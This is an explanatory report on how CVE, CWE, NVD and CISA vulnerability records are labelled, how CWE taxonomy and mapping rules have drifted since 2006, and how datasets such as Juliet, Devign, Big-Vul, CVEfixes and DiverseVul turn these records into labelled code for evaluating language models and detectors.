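# CWE, CVE and CISA data as ground truth for evaluating language models

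## What CVE, CWE, NVD and CISA records are and how they get their labels

The central public catalogue of known security flaws in software and hardware is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each listed flaw its own number, such as CVE-2018-15506. The CVE Program dates from 1999, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process* from NIST, the US standards agency. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains the list with government sponsorship. MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of flaw that cause vulnerabilities. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE records and adds data to some of them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, also adds data to CVE records and keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already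 used.

Researchers who test language models use these records as answer keys. They may show a model the description of a flaw and ask for its CWE number, or show it code and ask whether it contains the flaw. The model's score then depends partly on how accurate the records are, so it matters who wrote each field and what evidence they had.

### Weakness and vulnerability

A weakness is a kind of mistake, and a vulnerability is a case of it in a particular product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that may, in some circumstances, help to introduce vulnerabilities. For example, "stack-based buffer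 overflow" is a weakness in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Such an overflow in version 2.1 of a media player is a vulnerability, and can get a CVE number. Thousands of CVE records may share one CWE entry.

Deciding whether a vulnerability exists, and how many there are, takes judgment. Under the CVE Program's rules, an insecure default setting will often count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented one may not. If a buffer overflow can occur only after an integer overflow, the two should count as one vulnerability with one CVE ID, though the record may list more than one type or cause. If the answer is still unclear after a good-faith effort, the rules favour assigning an ID. The list therefore includes some doubtful entries by design. This helps people discuss problems early, but it means the list is not a clean set of true positives.

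### From discovery to a published record

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are the organisations that may assign CVE numbers and write the records. They include software suppliers, open-source projects, national response teams and firms that pay rewards for bug reports. When a researcher finds a flaw, the CNA whose remit fits best, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to act. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE can serve as the CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers a request from the supplier, but will accept one from the discoverer if the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached and the claim looks unique and valid.

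Once a CNA has made a flaw public it has 72 hours to publish the record. The rules in force since 25 August 2026 require four things of substance:

- at least one product that the flaw affects, or may affect;
- a description in English prose;
- at least one public reference with information about the specific flaw;
- the type or cause of the vulnerability.

The CVE Program recommends that the CNA use a CWE number for the type or cause, but does not require it. The 2026 version of the rules also added a clause that lets a CNA state that it does not yet know enough to name a type, if it supplies one later. The list does not include a severity score. The CVE Program does not apply rule changes to records already published, so a dataset that spans many years mixes records made under different sets of rules.

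The evidence behind these fields varies widely. A supplier writing about its own product can read the source code and the fix, while an outside CNA may have little more than the finder's account. MITRE's request form asks for a problem type, vendor, product, version, description and reference, so the finder may well supply the record's first wording and the first guess at the flaw's cause. In *VDB Woes*, jericho (2026), a veteran of this work, blames the source material more than database staff. Advisories come from people with very different skills and languages. They range from a one-line attack demonstration to a 40-page academic paper, and some are entirely false.

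### What NIST adds

A new record typically appears in the NVD within an hour. Enrichment, the adding of further labels, comes later, and since April 2026 NIST has scheduled it only for records that it ranks as priorities. NIST describes the work in five steps:

1. An analyst reads the references in the record, tags them by type and searches the web for anything else of use.
2. The analyst assigns a CWE number, choosing from a subset of the catalogue known as View-1003.
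3. If the record has no severity score, the analyst rates the flaw under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).
4. The analyst writes a statement of the affected products and versions in a machine-readable naming scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE).
5. A second experienced team member checks the result before publication.

NIST's analysts use only public material, and their process doesn't require them to run the software or reproduce the flaw. An NVD label is therefore a trained analyst's interpretation of what other people have published. That analyst may know less than the supplier did, but the second check and NIST's single method are advantages over having several hundred CNAs work separately.

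CVSS turns a set of ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests built partly on NVD records, lists the eight base metrics of version 3, which describe the flaw itself and not the network it sits in. Four cover where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. A fifth, scope, covers whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component. The last three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

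CVE-2024-0043 shows how the ratings combine. CISA's analysts rated it as needing local access and a user's action, with low complexity, no privileges required, unchanged scope and a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula turns those eight ratings into a score of 7.8, which counts as "high", so two analysts who reach different scores must disagree about at least one rating. The CVE description often has too little detail to settle such a disagreement. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate score needs material such as the original bug report or an analysis of a working attack.

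### What CISA publishes

The rating of CVE-2024-0043 comes from CISA's *Vulnrichment*, a public repository of data that the agency adds to CVE records. CISA was the first organisation the CVE Program authorised to add to records written by others. It writes in a separate section of the record and cannot alter what the CNA wrote. Since February 2024, CISA has given each new record three triage ratings, which cover evidence of exploitation, how easily an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives. If any of these is high enough and the CNA has left out the CWE number, the CVSS score or the product identifier, CISA's analysts try to add what is missing. For example, the CNA gave no CWE number for CVE-2024-3477, and an analyst inferred CWE-352 (cross-site request forgery) from the information available.

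When a CNA later supplies its own value, CISA withdraws the one it had added, so the same CVE number can have a different CWE label, from a different author, depending on when a researcher downloads the record. NIST's label may differ from both. A reference to "the CWE of this CVE" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also gives the label's source and the download date.

CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) lists flaws that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each entry to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy, such as an update. A failed attempt counts as exploitation, even against a honeypot (a decoy system set up to attract attackers), but scanning for the flaw or publishing code that demonstrates an attack does not. The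 tracker 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, a tiny fraction of all CVE records. An entry is good evidence that attackers tried to exploit the flaw, but absence from the catalogue is much weaker evidence that they did not, since CISA may lack reliable reports or the flaw may have no remedy.

CISA also issues advisories for operators of industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories, power grids and waterworks. A typical advisory covers one supplier's product, lists the CVE numbers and affected versions, and recommends what to do. One advisory can cover several CVE records, unlike a KEV entry or a Vulnrichment label, which covers only one.

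### The CWE hierarchy

MITRE's catalogue contains more than 900 weaknesses at four levels of detail. From the most abstract to the most specific, the levels are pillar, class, base and variant. Adam, Bulut and colleagues (2022), in *Attack Techniques and Threat Identification for Vulnerabilities*, trace one line of descent:

- **CWE-707, Improper Neutralization** (pillar). The product fails to make data safe before passing it on.
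- **CWE-74, Injection** (class). The data contains special elements that the receiving component treats as instructions.
- **CWE-79, Cross-site Scripting** (base). The product puts the unsafe data into a web page, and a visitor's browser runs it.
- **CWE-80, Basic XSS** (variant). The product fails to neutralise characters that form script-related HTML tags.

A flaw that fits CWE-80 also fits the other three. If the record has CWE-79 and a model answers CWE-80, an evaluator can't tell from the two numbers alone whether the model was wrong or more specific than the analyst.

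Vulnerabilities are spread unevenly over this tree. Adam and colleagues found that about 113,000 of the roughly 170,000 vulnerabilities in the NVD in June 2022 had a usable CWE label. Those labels covered only 266 catalogue entries. About 50,000 of the vulnerabilities fell under CWE-707, and 43 under another pillar, CWE-697 (Incorrect Comparison). A random sample of records will therefore test a few common weaknesses repeatedly and omit most of the catalogue.

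CWE also groups its entries into categories and views. A category is a collection of similar weaknesses, and MITRE tells analysts never to use one as a label. A view is a selection or arrangement of the catalogue for some audience. The Research View holds every weakness in a deep tree under ten pillars, while the view for software developers has about 400 in two shallow layers. View-1003, which the NVD uses, has about 130. MITRE prefers bases and variants as labels and accepts a class where neither fits, though each entry also has a note on whether analysts may use it.

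### Root-cause mapping, with MITRE's example

Root-cause mapping means choosing the CWE entry that names the flaw behind a vulnerability, not its consequence. This is difficult because CVE descriptions often focus on consequences. MITRE separates the language of a description into weakness ("improper bounds check"), prerequisite ("unauthenticated remote attacker") and technical impact ("gain privileges"). Only the weakness language supports a CWE label. "Unauthenticated remote attacker" only describes who can carry out the attack, though it sounds like a fault in access control.

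MITRE's worked example is CVE-2018-15506, a flaw in BubbleUPnP, a program for streaming media over a home network. The description, which Alam and colleagues reprint, begins by stating that the part of the program that reads XML, a text format for structured data, is "vulnerable to an XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack". The rest, which is most of the text, describes how remote, unauthenticated attackers can then read files with the user's permissions, capture a login exchange and crack the password, or relay the exchange to run commands on a Windows domain.

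In MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance*, the analyst keeps the quoted phrase and ignores what follows, since statements of what attackers can do are rarely useful for identifying a weakness. Searching the CWE site for the phrase returns CWE-611, Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference, whose page lists "XXE" as an alternate term. The definition also fits, since it describes a product that processes an XML document with links to outside material and embeds that material in its output. An analyst who focused on the commands the attacker can run might wrongly choose a command-injection entry, because those commands are a result of the attack and the weakness is in how the product handles XML.

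This case is easy because the description names the weakness, so a text search is nearly enough. Another of MITRE's examples is much harder. Its description says only "improper access control", which matches CWE-284, a pillar that is too vague to be useful. The analyst has to open the advisory in the references to learn that the product performs no authorization checks, which leads to CWE-862 (Missing Authorization). The advisory also shows that files are numbered consecutively, so an attacker can guess their identifiers, and the analyst adds CWE-340, which covers predictable identifiers. The description alone supports neither label, so a model that sees nothing else could reach them by guessing or by remembering the record.

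### Ground truth and reference labels

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the answers that researchers take as correct when they train or score a system. Adam and colleagues use the phrase for CWE labels that experts had assigned to CVE records, and trained a classifier on them. Such a label is more precisely a reference label, which a test treats as the correct answer whether or not it is true. The reference label for CVE-2018-15506 is very probably correct, but when a record's author had only a two-line advisory to work from, nobody may know whether the label is right.

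It is easy to see why test builders like these records all the same. They cost nothing, and there are a great many of them: NIST (2026) enriched nearly 42,000 in 2025 alone, far more than a research group could label by hand. Someone other than the test builder wrote the answers, which removes one obvious way to tilt a test. The records also have dates, so a builder can choose ones newer than a model's training data. (The year in the CVE number is a poor guide for this. It may be the year of disclosure, of publication or merely of reserving the number.)

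These records are written for practical security work, not as test answers. CVE numbers let people discussing a flaw be sure they mean the same one. NIST adds scores and product lists to help security staff decide what to fix first, and CISA uses KEV entries to tell US federal agencies which fixes are urgent. MITRE wants CWE labels for the broader purpose of tracking trends and directing investment, but a trend across thousands of records can still be visible when a fair number of the labels are imprecise. The CVE Program asks CNAs to correct material errors, but also tells them to consider the effort an update takes and the age of the record.

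In a last example from MITRE, the description contains the words "stack-based buffer over-read", for which the exact entry is CWE-126. The record is labeled with the parent, CWE-125, which MITRE calls "close enough". That is surely true for someone deciding whether to install a patch, but a test that accepts only the identical number would mark a model wrong for answering CWE-126.

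## 2006 to 2026: how the CWE taxonomy and its mapping rules changed

MITRE explains that an analyst working from View-1003 would have labelled the buffer over-read in the last example CWE-125, because the view doesn't include CWE-126. Whether a label counts as correct therefore depends partly on the list and rules the analyst had at the time. Both have changed many times since MITRE circulated early drafts of the catalogue in 2006, so a label can go out of date even though the bug hasn't changed.

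### A growing catalogue

CWE version 1.8, from early 2010, had 658 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *Differences between 1.7 and 1.8*. MITRE's *Differences between Version 3.0 and Version 4.0* lists 714 for version 3.0 (November 2017) and 839 for version 4.0 (February 2020). The latest version, 5.0, came out on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Its total of 1,477 entries also includes categories, views and entries that MITRE has withdrawn but still lists.

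Some of this growth matters little to anyone labelling software. Version 4.3 added 26 weaknesses, 20 of which concerned hardware design (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2020). Version 4.14, released in February 2024, added four, all concerning transient execution, in which a processor runs instructions ahead of time and may discard the results. MITRE split the subject into a general entry, CWE-1420, for leaks of sensitive information during transient execution, and three entries for narrower mechanisms, CWE-1421, CWE-1422 and CWE-1423. Before 2024, an analyst labelling such a flaw had to use a broader entry, perhaps CWE-203, which covers side-channel attacks.

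MITRE also occasionally withdraws ("deprecates") entries. Its *Deprecated Entries* lists 67, of which only 28 are weaknesses. A withdrawn entry stays on the site, usually with a pointer to its replacement. In 2017, for example, MITRE withdrew CWE-592 (Authentication Bypass Issues) because CWE-287 (Improper Authentication) already covered the same ideas.

CWE-613 (Insufficient Session Expiration) covers websites that go on accepting old logins. It was still on NVD's list of usable labels in August 2026, but had been withdrawn by version 5.0 in October. Any record that still carries it now has a label that MITRE prohibits, even though the bug itself hasn't changed.

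### From 19 entries to 130

Mosievskiy (2026), in *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, names four labels that NVD records use as catch-alls:

- CWE-20, Improper Input Validation;
- CWE-119, which covers any read or write outside the bounds of a memory buffer;
- CWE-264, Permissions, Privileges, and Access Controls;
- CWE-399, Resource Management Errors.

The habit comes from the list of 19 entries that NIST's analysts used from the summer of 2007 until 2016, which included all four. The list survives as MITRE's *Weaknesses Originally Used by NVD from 2008 to 2016*. Six of the 19, including CWE-264 and CWE-399, were categories, not weaknesses. An analyst in 2010 who filed a heap overflow under CWE-119 was being as exact as the list allowed. Many other projects adopted the same list, and MITRE's *Permissions, Privileges, and Access Controls* (2006) now suggests that NIST's example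 may be why CWE-264 became so common.

In 2016 NIST moved to a list derived from MITRE's View-1003, *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities*. The view arranges about 130 weaknesses in two layers, with no categories. MITRE describes it as incomplete by design, since a short list of common weaknesses is easier for people to use. NIST helped build the view, supplying many of the relationships between entries.

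The new list dropped CWE-264 and CWE-399 for future records but kept CWE-20 and CWE-119, which remained popular with suppliers and researchers. In 2019 both entered the Top 25, MITRE's ranking of the most dangerous weaknesses. According to SecurityWeek, the CWE team explained that people often used such broad classes to describe a root cause.

A broad CWE label can result from careless mapping or from a record that contains too little detail. MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022) describes the changes its staff made after rereading a subset of records from 2020 and 2021 for the 2022 ranking. They moved more than 150 records from CWE-77 (Command Injection) to the more specific CWE-78 (OS Command Injection), but kept over 200 at CWE-77, mostly because "command injection" was the only description available. They moved more than 300 records from CWE-269 (Improper Privilege Management) to "insufficient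 information" because phrases like "privilege escalation" describe a consequence rather than a weakness. At least 2,507 records from those two years had too little detail for anyone to identify the weakness. A model can't be expected to recover a precise label from such a record, and a precise reference label on one would itself be suspect.

### How MITRE came to restrict its own entries

MITRE has discouraged the use of categories as labels since at least 2019, and it published general guidance on choosing a CWE in March 2021. In June 2022, its Top 25 staff still hoped to offer tools that would flag discouraged or prohibited entries. On 29 June 2023, version 4.12 gave every entry a section of mapping notes, which only a small number had before (MITRE, 2023). In version 4.14, released on 29 February 2024, MITRE put each entry's mapping permission under its title.

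Each CWE entry has one of four labels that tell analysts whether they can map a real vulnerability to it. An analyst can use an ALLOWED entry, and can use an ALLOWED-WITH-REVIEW entry after reading its notes carefully. An analyst should not use a DISCOURAGED entry and must not use a PROHIBITED one. Categories, views and withdrawn entries are PROHIBITED, while CWE-20 and CWE-119 are DISCOURAGED. MITRE's *CWE-119* gives as one reason for caution that "buffer overflow" has several meanings. Some people use the term only for a write past the end of a buffer, and others use it for any access outside the buffer, in either direction.

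View-1003 does not match MITRE's mapping permissions well. It includes CWE-119, which MITRE discourages for mapping, but omits the far more precise CWE-122 (Heap-based Buffer Overflow). An analyst who uses only the view therefore files a heap overflow under CWE-122's parent, CWE-787 (Out-of-bounds Write).

Labelling seems to have improved. The share of labels that were DISCOURAGED entries fell from 10.19% in the 2024 Top 25 to 5.42% in the 2025 edition, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), and CWE-119 dropped out of the ranking. Some of this decline comes from a change of method. Until 2025, MITRE's staff converted every label to its nearest equivalent in View-1003, which replaced specific labels with broader ones. CWE-269 had 219 records in the 2025 data, but would have had 633 under the old conversion. MITRE reports that the share of DISCOURAGED labels fell even with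 the conversion, so the improvement is real but probably smaller than the two percentages suggest. CNAs also did more of the labelling, supplying a CWE for 67% of records in the 2025 data, up from 53%. The older labels remain in the database. In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that over 16% of the CWE assignments they examined use DISCOURAGED or PROHIBITED entries.

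### Four kinds of drift

A reference label can drift out of date in four ways, and each needs a different repair.

1. **The catalogue changes.** An old record labelled CWE-592 now points to a withdrawn entry. The repair is easy where MITRE names one replacement, as it does here with CWE-287, because a script can swap the numbers.
2. **The mapping rules change.** CWE-264 still exists and still covers access control, but a label that was routine in 2012 is now PROHIBITED. No script can fix this one. MITRE suggests looking among the descendants of CWE-284 (Improper Access Control), which is itself DISCOURAGED, so somebody has to reread the record and decide what went wrong.
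3. **The labelling body's list lags behind the catalogue.** The over-read that got CWE-125 is MITRE's own example. An evaluator can allow for the lag by converting a model's answer to its nearest ancestor on the shorter list before comparing, much as MITRE did for its rankings.
4. **Someone revises the record.** NVD regularly changes old entries, and MITRE's staff downloaded the 2020 and 2021 records four times between December 2021 and June 2022 to keep up. They also sent their corrections to NIST, which might not adopt them all. Nor is a later label always a better one: Nong and colleagues found that NVD updates can add a wrong CWE to a record that already has the right one. The only protection is to keep a dated copy.

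### One heap overflow, three labels

Suppose a program reads a message from the network and copies it into a block of heap memory (memory that a program requests while it runs) without checking that the message fits. A long message overwrites the memory beyond the block. If a model given this code answers CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow, it is correct and about as specific as the catalogue gets, but its score depends on who labelled the record and when.

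| Author of the reference label | Reference label | CWE-122 under exact match | CWE-122 if a direct parent or child also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST analyst in 2010, with the list of 19 | CWE-119 | Wrong | Wrong, as CWE-119 is two levels up |
| NIST analyst in 2022, with View-1003 | CWE-787 | Wrong | Right |
| CNA in 2025, with the full catalogue | CWE-122 | Right | Right |

A model that answered CWE-787 would be right under exact match only in the 2022 case. CWE-787 is less informative than CWE-122, but it would do better on a test made from NVD's own recent labels. A model's exact-match score therefore depends on whether its answers fit NVD's list as well as on whether it identifies the bug correctly. For example, when Mosievskiy ran a small classifier on the CTIBench questions, it got only 24.2% of the CWE-787 items right, almost entirely because it answered with more specific entries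 such as CWE-122.

Hierarchy-aware scoring helps, but its results can depend on which CWE view supplies the hierarchy. The flaw in this program also fits CWE-120 (Classic Buffer Overflow), which covers copying data without checking its size. CWE-120 is a direct child of CWE-119 in View-1003 but not in the Research View. If the reference label were CWE-119, a scorer that accepted direct children would mark CWE-120 right under View-1003 and wrong under the Research View.

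In CWE version 5.0, MITRE started to record more about how neighbouring entries relate. It added an "Overlaps" relationship for the uncommon cases in which entries partly overlap, and a way to state how a child differs from its parent. An evaluator could use these links to give credit for a near answer, but a scorer written for earlier versions would ignore them because it checks only parents and children.

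### Entries for AI systems

In late 2024, MITRE added an entry specifically for prompt injection, CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, in version 4.16. Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an outsider reaches a language model and changes what the model does. A few months earlier, MITRE had added AI and machine learning as a technology type that entries can name (MITRE, *Schema Differences between Version 7.1 and Version 7.2*, 2024). Version 4.17 included a major update to an existing entry on adversarial inputs, which are altered so that an automated recognition system misreads them (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2025). In April 2026, MITRE grouped the common AI-related weaknesses in a separate view.

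These entries are of little use for classifying older bugs, because a record from before late 2024 can carry CWE-1427 only if someone added it later. As of April 2025, MITRE had last changed the membership of View-1003 in October 2022, two years before CWE-1427 existed, so a NIST analyst who kept to the view had to file a prompt injection under a broader entry, such as CWE-74 (Injection) or CWE-77. A chart of CWE-1427 records by year would make prompt injection appear to start around the end of 2024, when the label was introduced, although the problem is older.

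A test built on these labels would also be unfair to models whose training data end before late 2024. Those models can't have seen the number CWE-1427, so they could describe the flaw correctly and still fail under exact-match scoring.

### What a dataset should store

A dataset should give the CWE version along with each label's source and download date, so that later readers can tell which kind of drift has affected a label. Anyone who uses hierarchy-aware scoring should also name the CWE view, because of cases like CWE-120.

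A year or a month is not precise enough to identify a CWE version. MITRE changed the relationships in View-1003 on 19 September 2019 and again four days later. In January 2026 it released an unscheduled version, 4.19.1, to correct wrong relationships in the view for the 2025 Top 25. Recording the version takes very little effort. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), a study of flaws in the servers that connect language models to outside tools, does it in one table row, which gives version 4.19.1 and the 399 weaknesses drawn from it.

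In October 2026 MITRE published CWE versions 5.0 and 4.21 on the same day, so a release date no longer identifies a single version. Version 4.21 keeps the older data format for people whose software depends on it. In 5.0 MITRE renamed "Category" to "Grouping" because people kept confusing categories with classes. A script that filters categories out of the possible answers by searching for the old name will find none in 5.0, and could leave categories such as CWE-264 in as valid answers.

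## Up to 2023: turning vulnerability records into labelled code

A CVE record describes a flaw in prose and usually contains no source code. Anyone testing whether a model can find flaws in code needs the code too, with a label on each piece. Until about 2023, researchers mostly got such labels in one of two ways. They wrote programs with flaws in them on purpose, or they took fixes that developers had already made and worked backwards to the code that each fix replaced. (A few projects used the alerts of static analysers, tools that inspect code without running it, but these raise many false alarms.)

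### Flaws written in on purpose

NIST started the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD) in 2005 so that people could test static analysers on programs with known bugs. Black (2025) reports in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)* that the collection has more than 450,000 programs in five languages, with examples of over 150 kinds of weakness. Most of the programs are a page or two of synthetic code written by generator programs.

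The US National Security Agency first released Juliet, a suite within SARD, in December 2010. Version 1.3, from October 2017, has 64,099 test cases in C and C++ and 28,886 in Java (Black, 2018, *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*). The C and C++ cases cover 118 CWEs (NIST, 2017, *Juliet Test Suite for C/C++*). Each case has one function meant to contain the bug and at least one that does much the same thing without it. The file name gives the CWE number. Variants of a case change the data type or add complexity around the bug, which can be as simple as putting the code inside `if (5 == 5)`.

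Juliet's developers picked the CWE for each test case before writing the code, so nobody has to interpret an advisory to label it. The label therefore records the flaw they intended, which the code may not contain. In version 1.2, 96 of the C cases measured a string wrongly and allocated too little memory for it, which should have caused an overflow, but they then copied only as many bytes as they had allocated, so nothing overflowed. Some of these cases also had the wrong label, CWE-121 (stack-based buffer overflow), although the memory was on the heap. NIST corrected them in version 1.3, together with 5,200 command-injection cases that had no injection on Unix. Errors like these come from a shared template, so they are fairly easy to fix in bulk once somebody notices them.

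The bigger problem for machine learning is that the code is artificial. Black cites a master's thesis by Nascimento and warns that anyone who trains a model on Juliet should take the greatest care. Function names correlate strongly with the answers, so a model can learn to predict the answers from the names rather than from the bugs. Many of the cases are also effectively duplicates.

Black wants a test suite to have realistic code, known bugs, and a large and varied supply of them. Synthetic suites lack realistic code, and nobody knows all the bugs in ordinary open-source code. Real code with CVE records is realistic and has known bugs, but Black finds that the cases are relatively few and lack variety. NIST's team traced 228 CVE records back to source code changes in nine programs. The mined datasets were built by automating roughly this job for thousands of records.

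### From a CVE record to labelled functions

Open-source developers record each change to their code as a commit. If a CVE record links to the fixing commit, a script can turn the pair into labelled examples. Bhandari, Naseer and Moonen (2021), in *CVEfixes*, describe the path from record to code, and Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, spell out the rules for labelling functions. Put together, the procedure is:

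1. Take a CVE record from the NVD.
2. Follow its reference to the fixing commit, and extract the code from just before and just after it.
3. Label every function that the commit changed: the old version is vulnerable, the new version safe.
4. Label the untouched functions in the same files safe.
5. Copy the CWE number from the NVD.

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160), a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, makes a good example because its patch is small. One computer can send another a short "heartbeat" message to check that the connection is alive, and the receiver sends the same data back. The message includes the length of its data, which OpenSSL used without checking. An attacker could therefore send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and get back whatever lay next to them in memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time.

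NVD's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* links to the commit that fixed the vulnerability, which NIST labels CWE-125, Out-of-bounds Read. The commit, Henson's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, changes `dtls1_process_heartbeat` in `d1_both.c` and `tls1_process_heartbeat` in `t1_lib.c`, which handle heartbeats for two versions of the encryption protocol. The new code adds up the sizes of the message's parts, using the stated length for the data, and discards the message if the total is more than the number of bytes received.

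Step 3 labels the old versions of these two functions as vulnerable and the new versions as safe, which gives four examples. Step 4 adds all the other functions in the two files as safe examples, and step 5 attaches CWE-125 to the two vulnerable examples, all without anyone having read the code.

### What the procedure assumes

Step 2 assumes that the link works and leads to a fix. The NVD now marks the Heartbleed link as broken, though copies of the commit survive elsewhere. Bhandari and colleagues would have missed the fix even if the link worked, because it pointed to OpenSSL's own server and they collected code only from GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Those three sites host just over 80% of the fixes that the NVD links to. A working link can also lead to the wrong commit. Developers discussing a bug often cite the change that caused it, and a script that mistook that change for the fix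 would reverse the labels. Chen and colleagues dropped any commit mentioned in a comment that contains "introduced" or "first included", and checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions.

Step 3 relies on the assumption that every changed function was vulnerable. This holds for Heartbleed, where both functions lacked the same check, but fails when a developer fixes a bug and tidies up other code in the same commit. CVEfixes seems to contain an extreme case. GeniXCMS, a web publishing system, accounts for 14,235 of the 50,322 changed methods (functions) in the first release, yet it isn't among the ten projects with the most fixing commits. The tenth project has 43 such commits, so GeniXCMS must average at least 330 methods per commit. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that developers may have had to make each fix in many places because of how they had divided up the code.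 It seems at least as likely that most of these methods were unrelated to any vulnerability.

Step 4 assumes that code the fix didn't change is safe, but Heartbleed is a counterexample. The file `d1_both.c` also contains `dtls1_reassemble_fragment`, which puts together messages that arrive in pieces. The Heartbleed commit didn't change this function, so the procedure labels it safe. About five weeks later, *Fix for CVE-2014-0195* (Henson, 2014) repaired a buffer overrun in it that might have let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. The version-control system identifies each version of a file by its contents, and the second patch starts from the version that Henson's Heartbleed patch produced, 2e8cf68, so the function labelled safe in April was the same vulnerable code that was fixed in May. The public record of the second flaw, republished in INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0195* (2014), dates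 only from 5 June, so a dataset built in April or May could hardly have avoided the error.

Chen and colleagues later built a dataset using a method that can remove some of these mistakes. They process all the vulnerable functions first, then drop any later function whose text is identical. If both OpenSSL fixes are in the collection, this removes the copy of the function wrongly labelled "safe". The method works only for flaws that have been found and included in the dataset, and it misses copies that differ by even a single space.

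Labelling the new version safe assumes the fix is complete. Bhandari and colleagues warn that a commit can fix only part of a vulnerability and leave the rest to later commits. The version labelled safe is then still vulnerable, and it may differ from the version labelled vulnerable by only a line or two.

Step 5 copies the NVD's labels, including those that are broad, missing or now prohibited. In the first release of CVEfixes, 408 CVE records have the catch-all CWE-119, 382 have CWE-20 and 143 have the now prohibited CWE-264. Another 358 have no real CWE, only a note that the NVD had too little information or found no suitable entry. CWE-399, also now prohibited, is among the ten most common labels in DiverseVul.

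### Devign, Big-Vul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul

These four datasets all take vulnerable functions from the code that a fix replaced, but they find their fixes differently. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) used the commit histories of four large C projects rather than CVE records. It kept commits whose messages contained security-related keywords, and four security researchers then spent about 600 hours sorting these by whether they fixed a vulnerability. Big-Vul (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) links code changes to CVE entries from 2002 to 2019. CVEfixes also links code changes to CVE entries, but covers several languages, and its tool is public, so anyone can rebuild the dataset with newer records. DiverseVul draws on two sites where people report and discuss security issues.

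The counts below come from Chen and colleagues, who processed all four. The Devign counts cover FFmpeg and QEMU, the two projects in its public release.

| | Devign | Big-Vul | CVEfixes | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
| Source of fixes | Project commit histories | CVE records in the NVD | CVE records in the NVD | Snyk and Red Hat Bugzilla |
| How a commit counts as a fix | Researchers read it | The CVE record links to it | The CVE record links to it | The issue page links to it, after filtering |
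| Language | C | C and C++ | 27 languages (C and C++ only in the rows below) | C and C++ |
| Projects | 2 | 348 | 564 | 797 |
| Vulnerable functions | 11,888 | 11,823 | 8,932 | 18,945 |
| CWEs | None | 91 | 127 | 150 |

Devign's hand-sorting addresses the risk that a commit didn't fix a vulnerability, but Devign still assumes that every function changed by a fix was vulnerable. Bhandari and colleagues criticise Devign for this, though anyone who takes vulnerable functions from CVEfixes in the usual way makes the same assumption.

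Devign's safe functions are ones that developers changed in commits that did not fix a vulnerability, so it does not assume that untouched code is safe. This also keeps the two classes close in size, with 27,652 vulnerable functions and 31,313 safe ones across the original four projects. DiverseVul, which counts untouched functions as safe, has 18,945 vulnerable functions and 330,492 safe ones.

DiverseVul takes its CWE numbers from the NVD when an issue's title mentions a CVE number. When developers had given an issue their own category, Chen and colleagues matched that category by hand to one of 25 common CWEs. About 85% of the vulnerable functions have a CWE.

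The datasets overlap a good deal. When Chen and colleagues merged DiverseVul with five earlier collections, including the other three discussed here, only 10,845 of DiverseVul's 18,945 vulnerable functions were new. The Linux kernel supplies nearly a fifth of the commits in each of CVEfixes and DiverseVul.

Extracting functions from files can also introduce errors. *MegaVul* (2024) reports that Big-Vul contains functions that were wrongly merged. When Chen and colleagues checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable in DiverseVul by hand, only 60% of the labels were correct.

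### The detection scores of the time

Most detectors from these years were small neural networks that researchers trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest. The usual measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags).

Zhou and colleagues reported an F1 of 73.3% for their detector, also called Devign, on the four projects combined, and 85.0% on the Linux kernel. About two thirds of the Linux functions in the dataset were vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have had an F1 of about 81% on Linux, only about 4 points below Devign. On the combined data, it would have had an F1 of about 64%, about 9 points below Devign.

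Most functions in real software are not vulnerable, so Zhou and colleagues also tested Devign on a sample in which only 10% of the functions were. Its F1 on the combined data fell to 27.3%, whereas flagging every function would have given about 18%. Devign still did much better than the three static analysers in the comparison, the best of which scored 10.4%. In another test it flagged 74% of 112 vulnerable functions from recent CVE records, but that set contained no safe functions, so the test could not measure false alarms.

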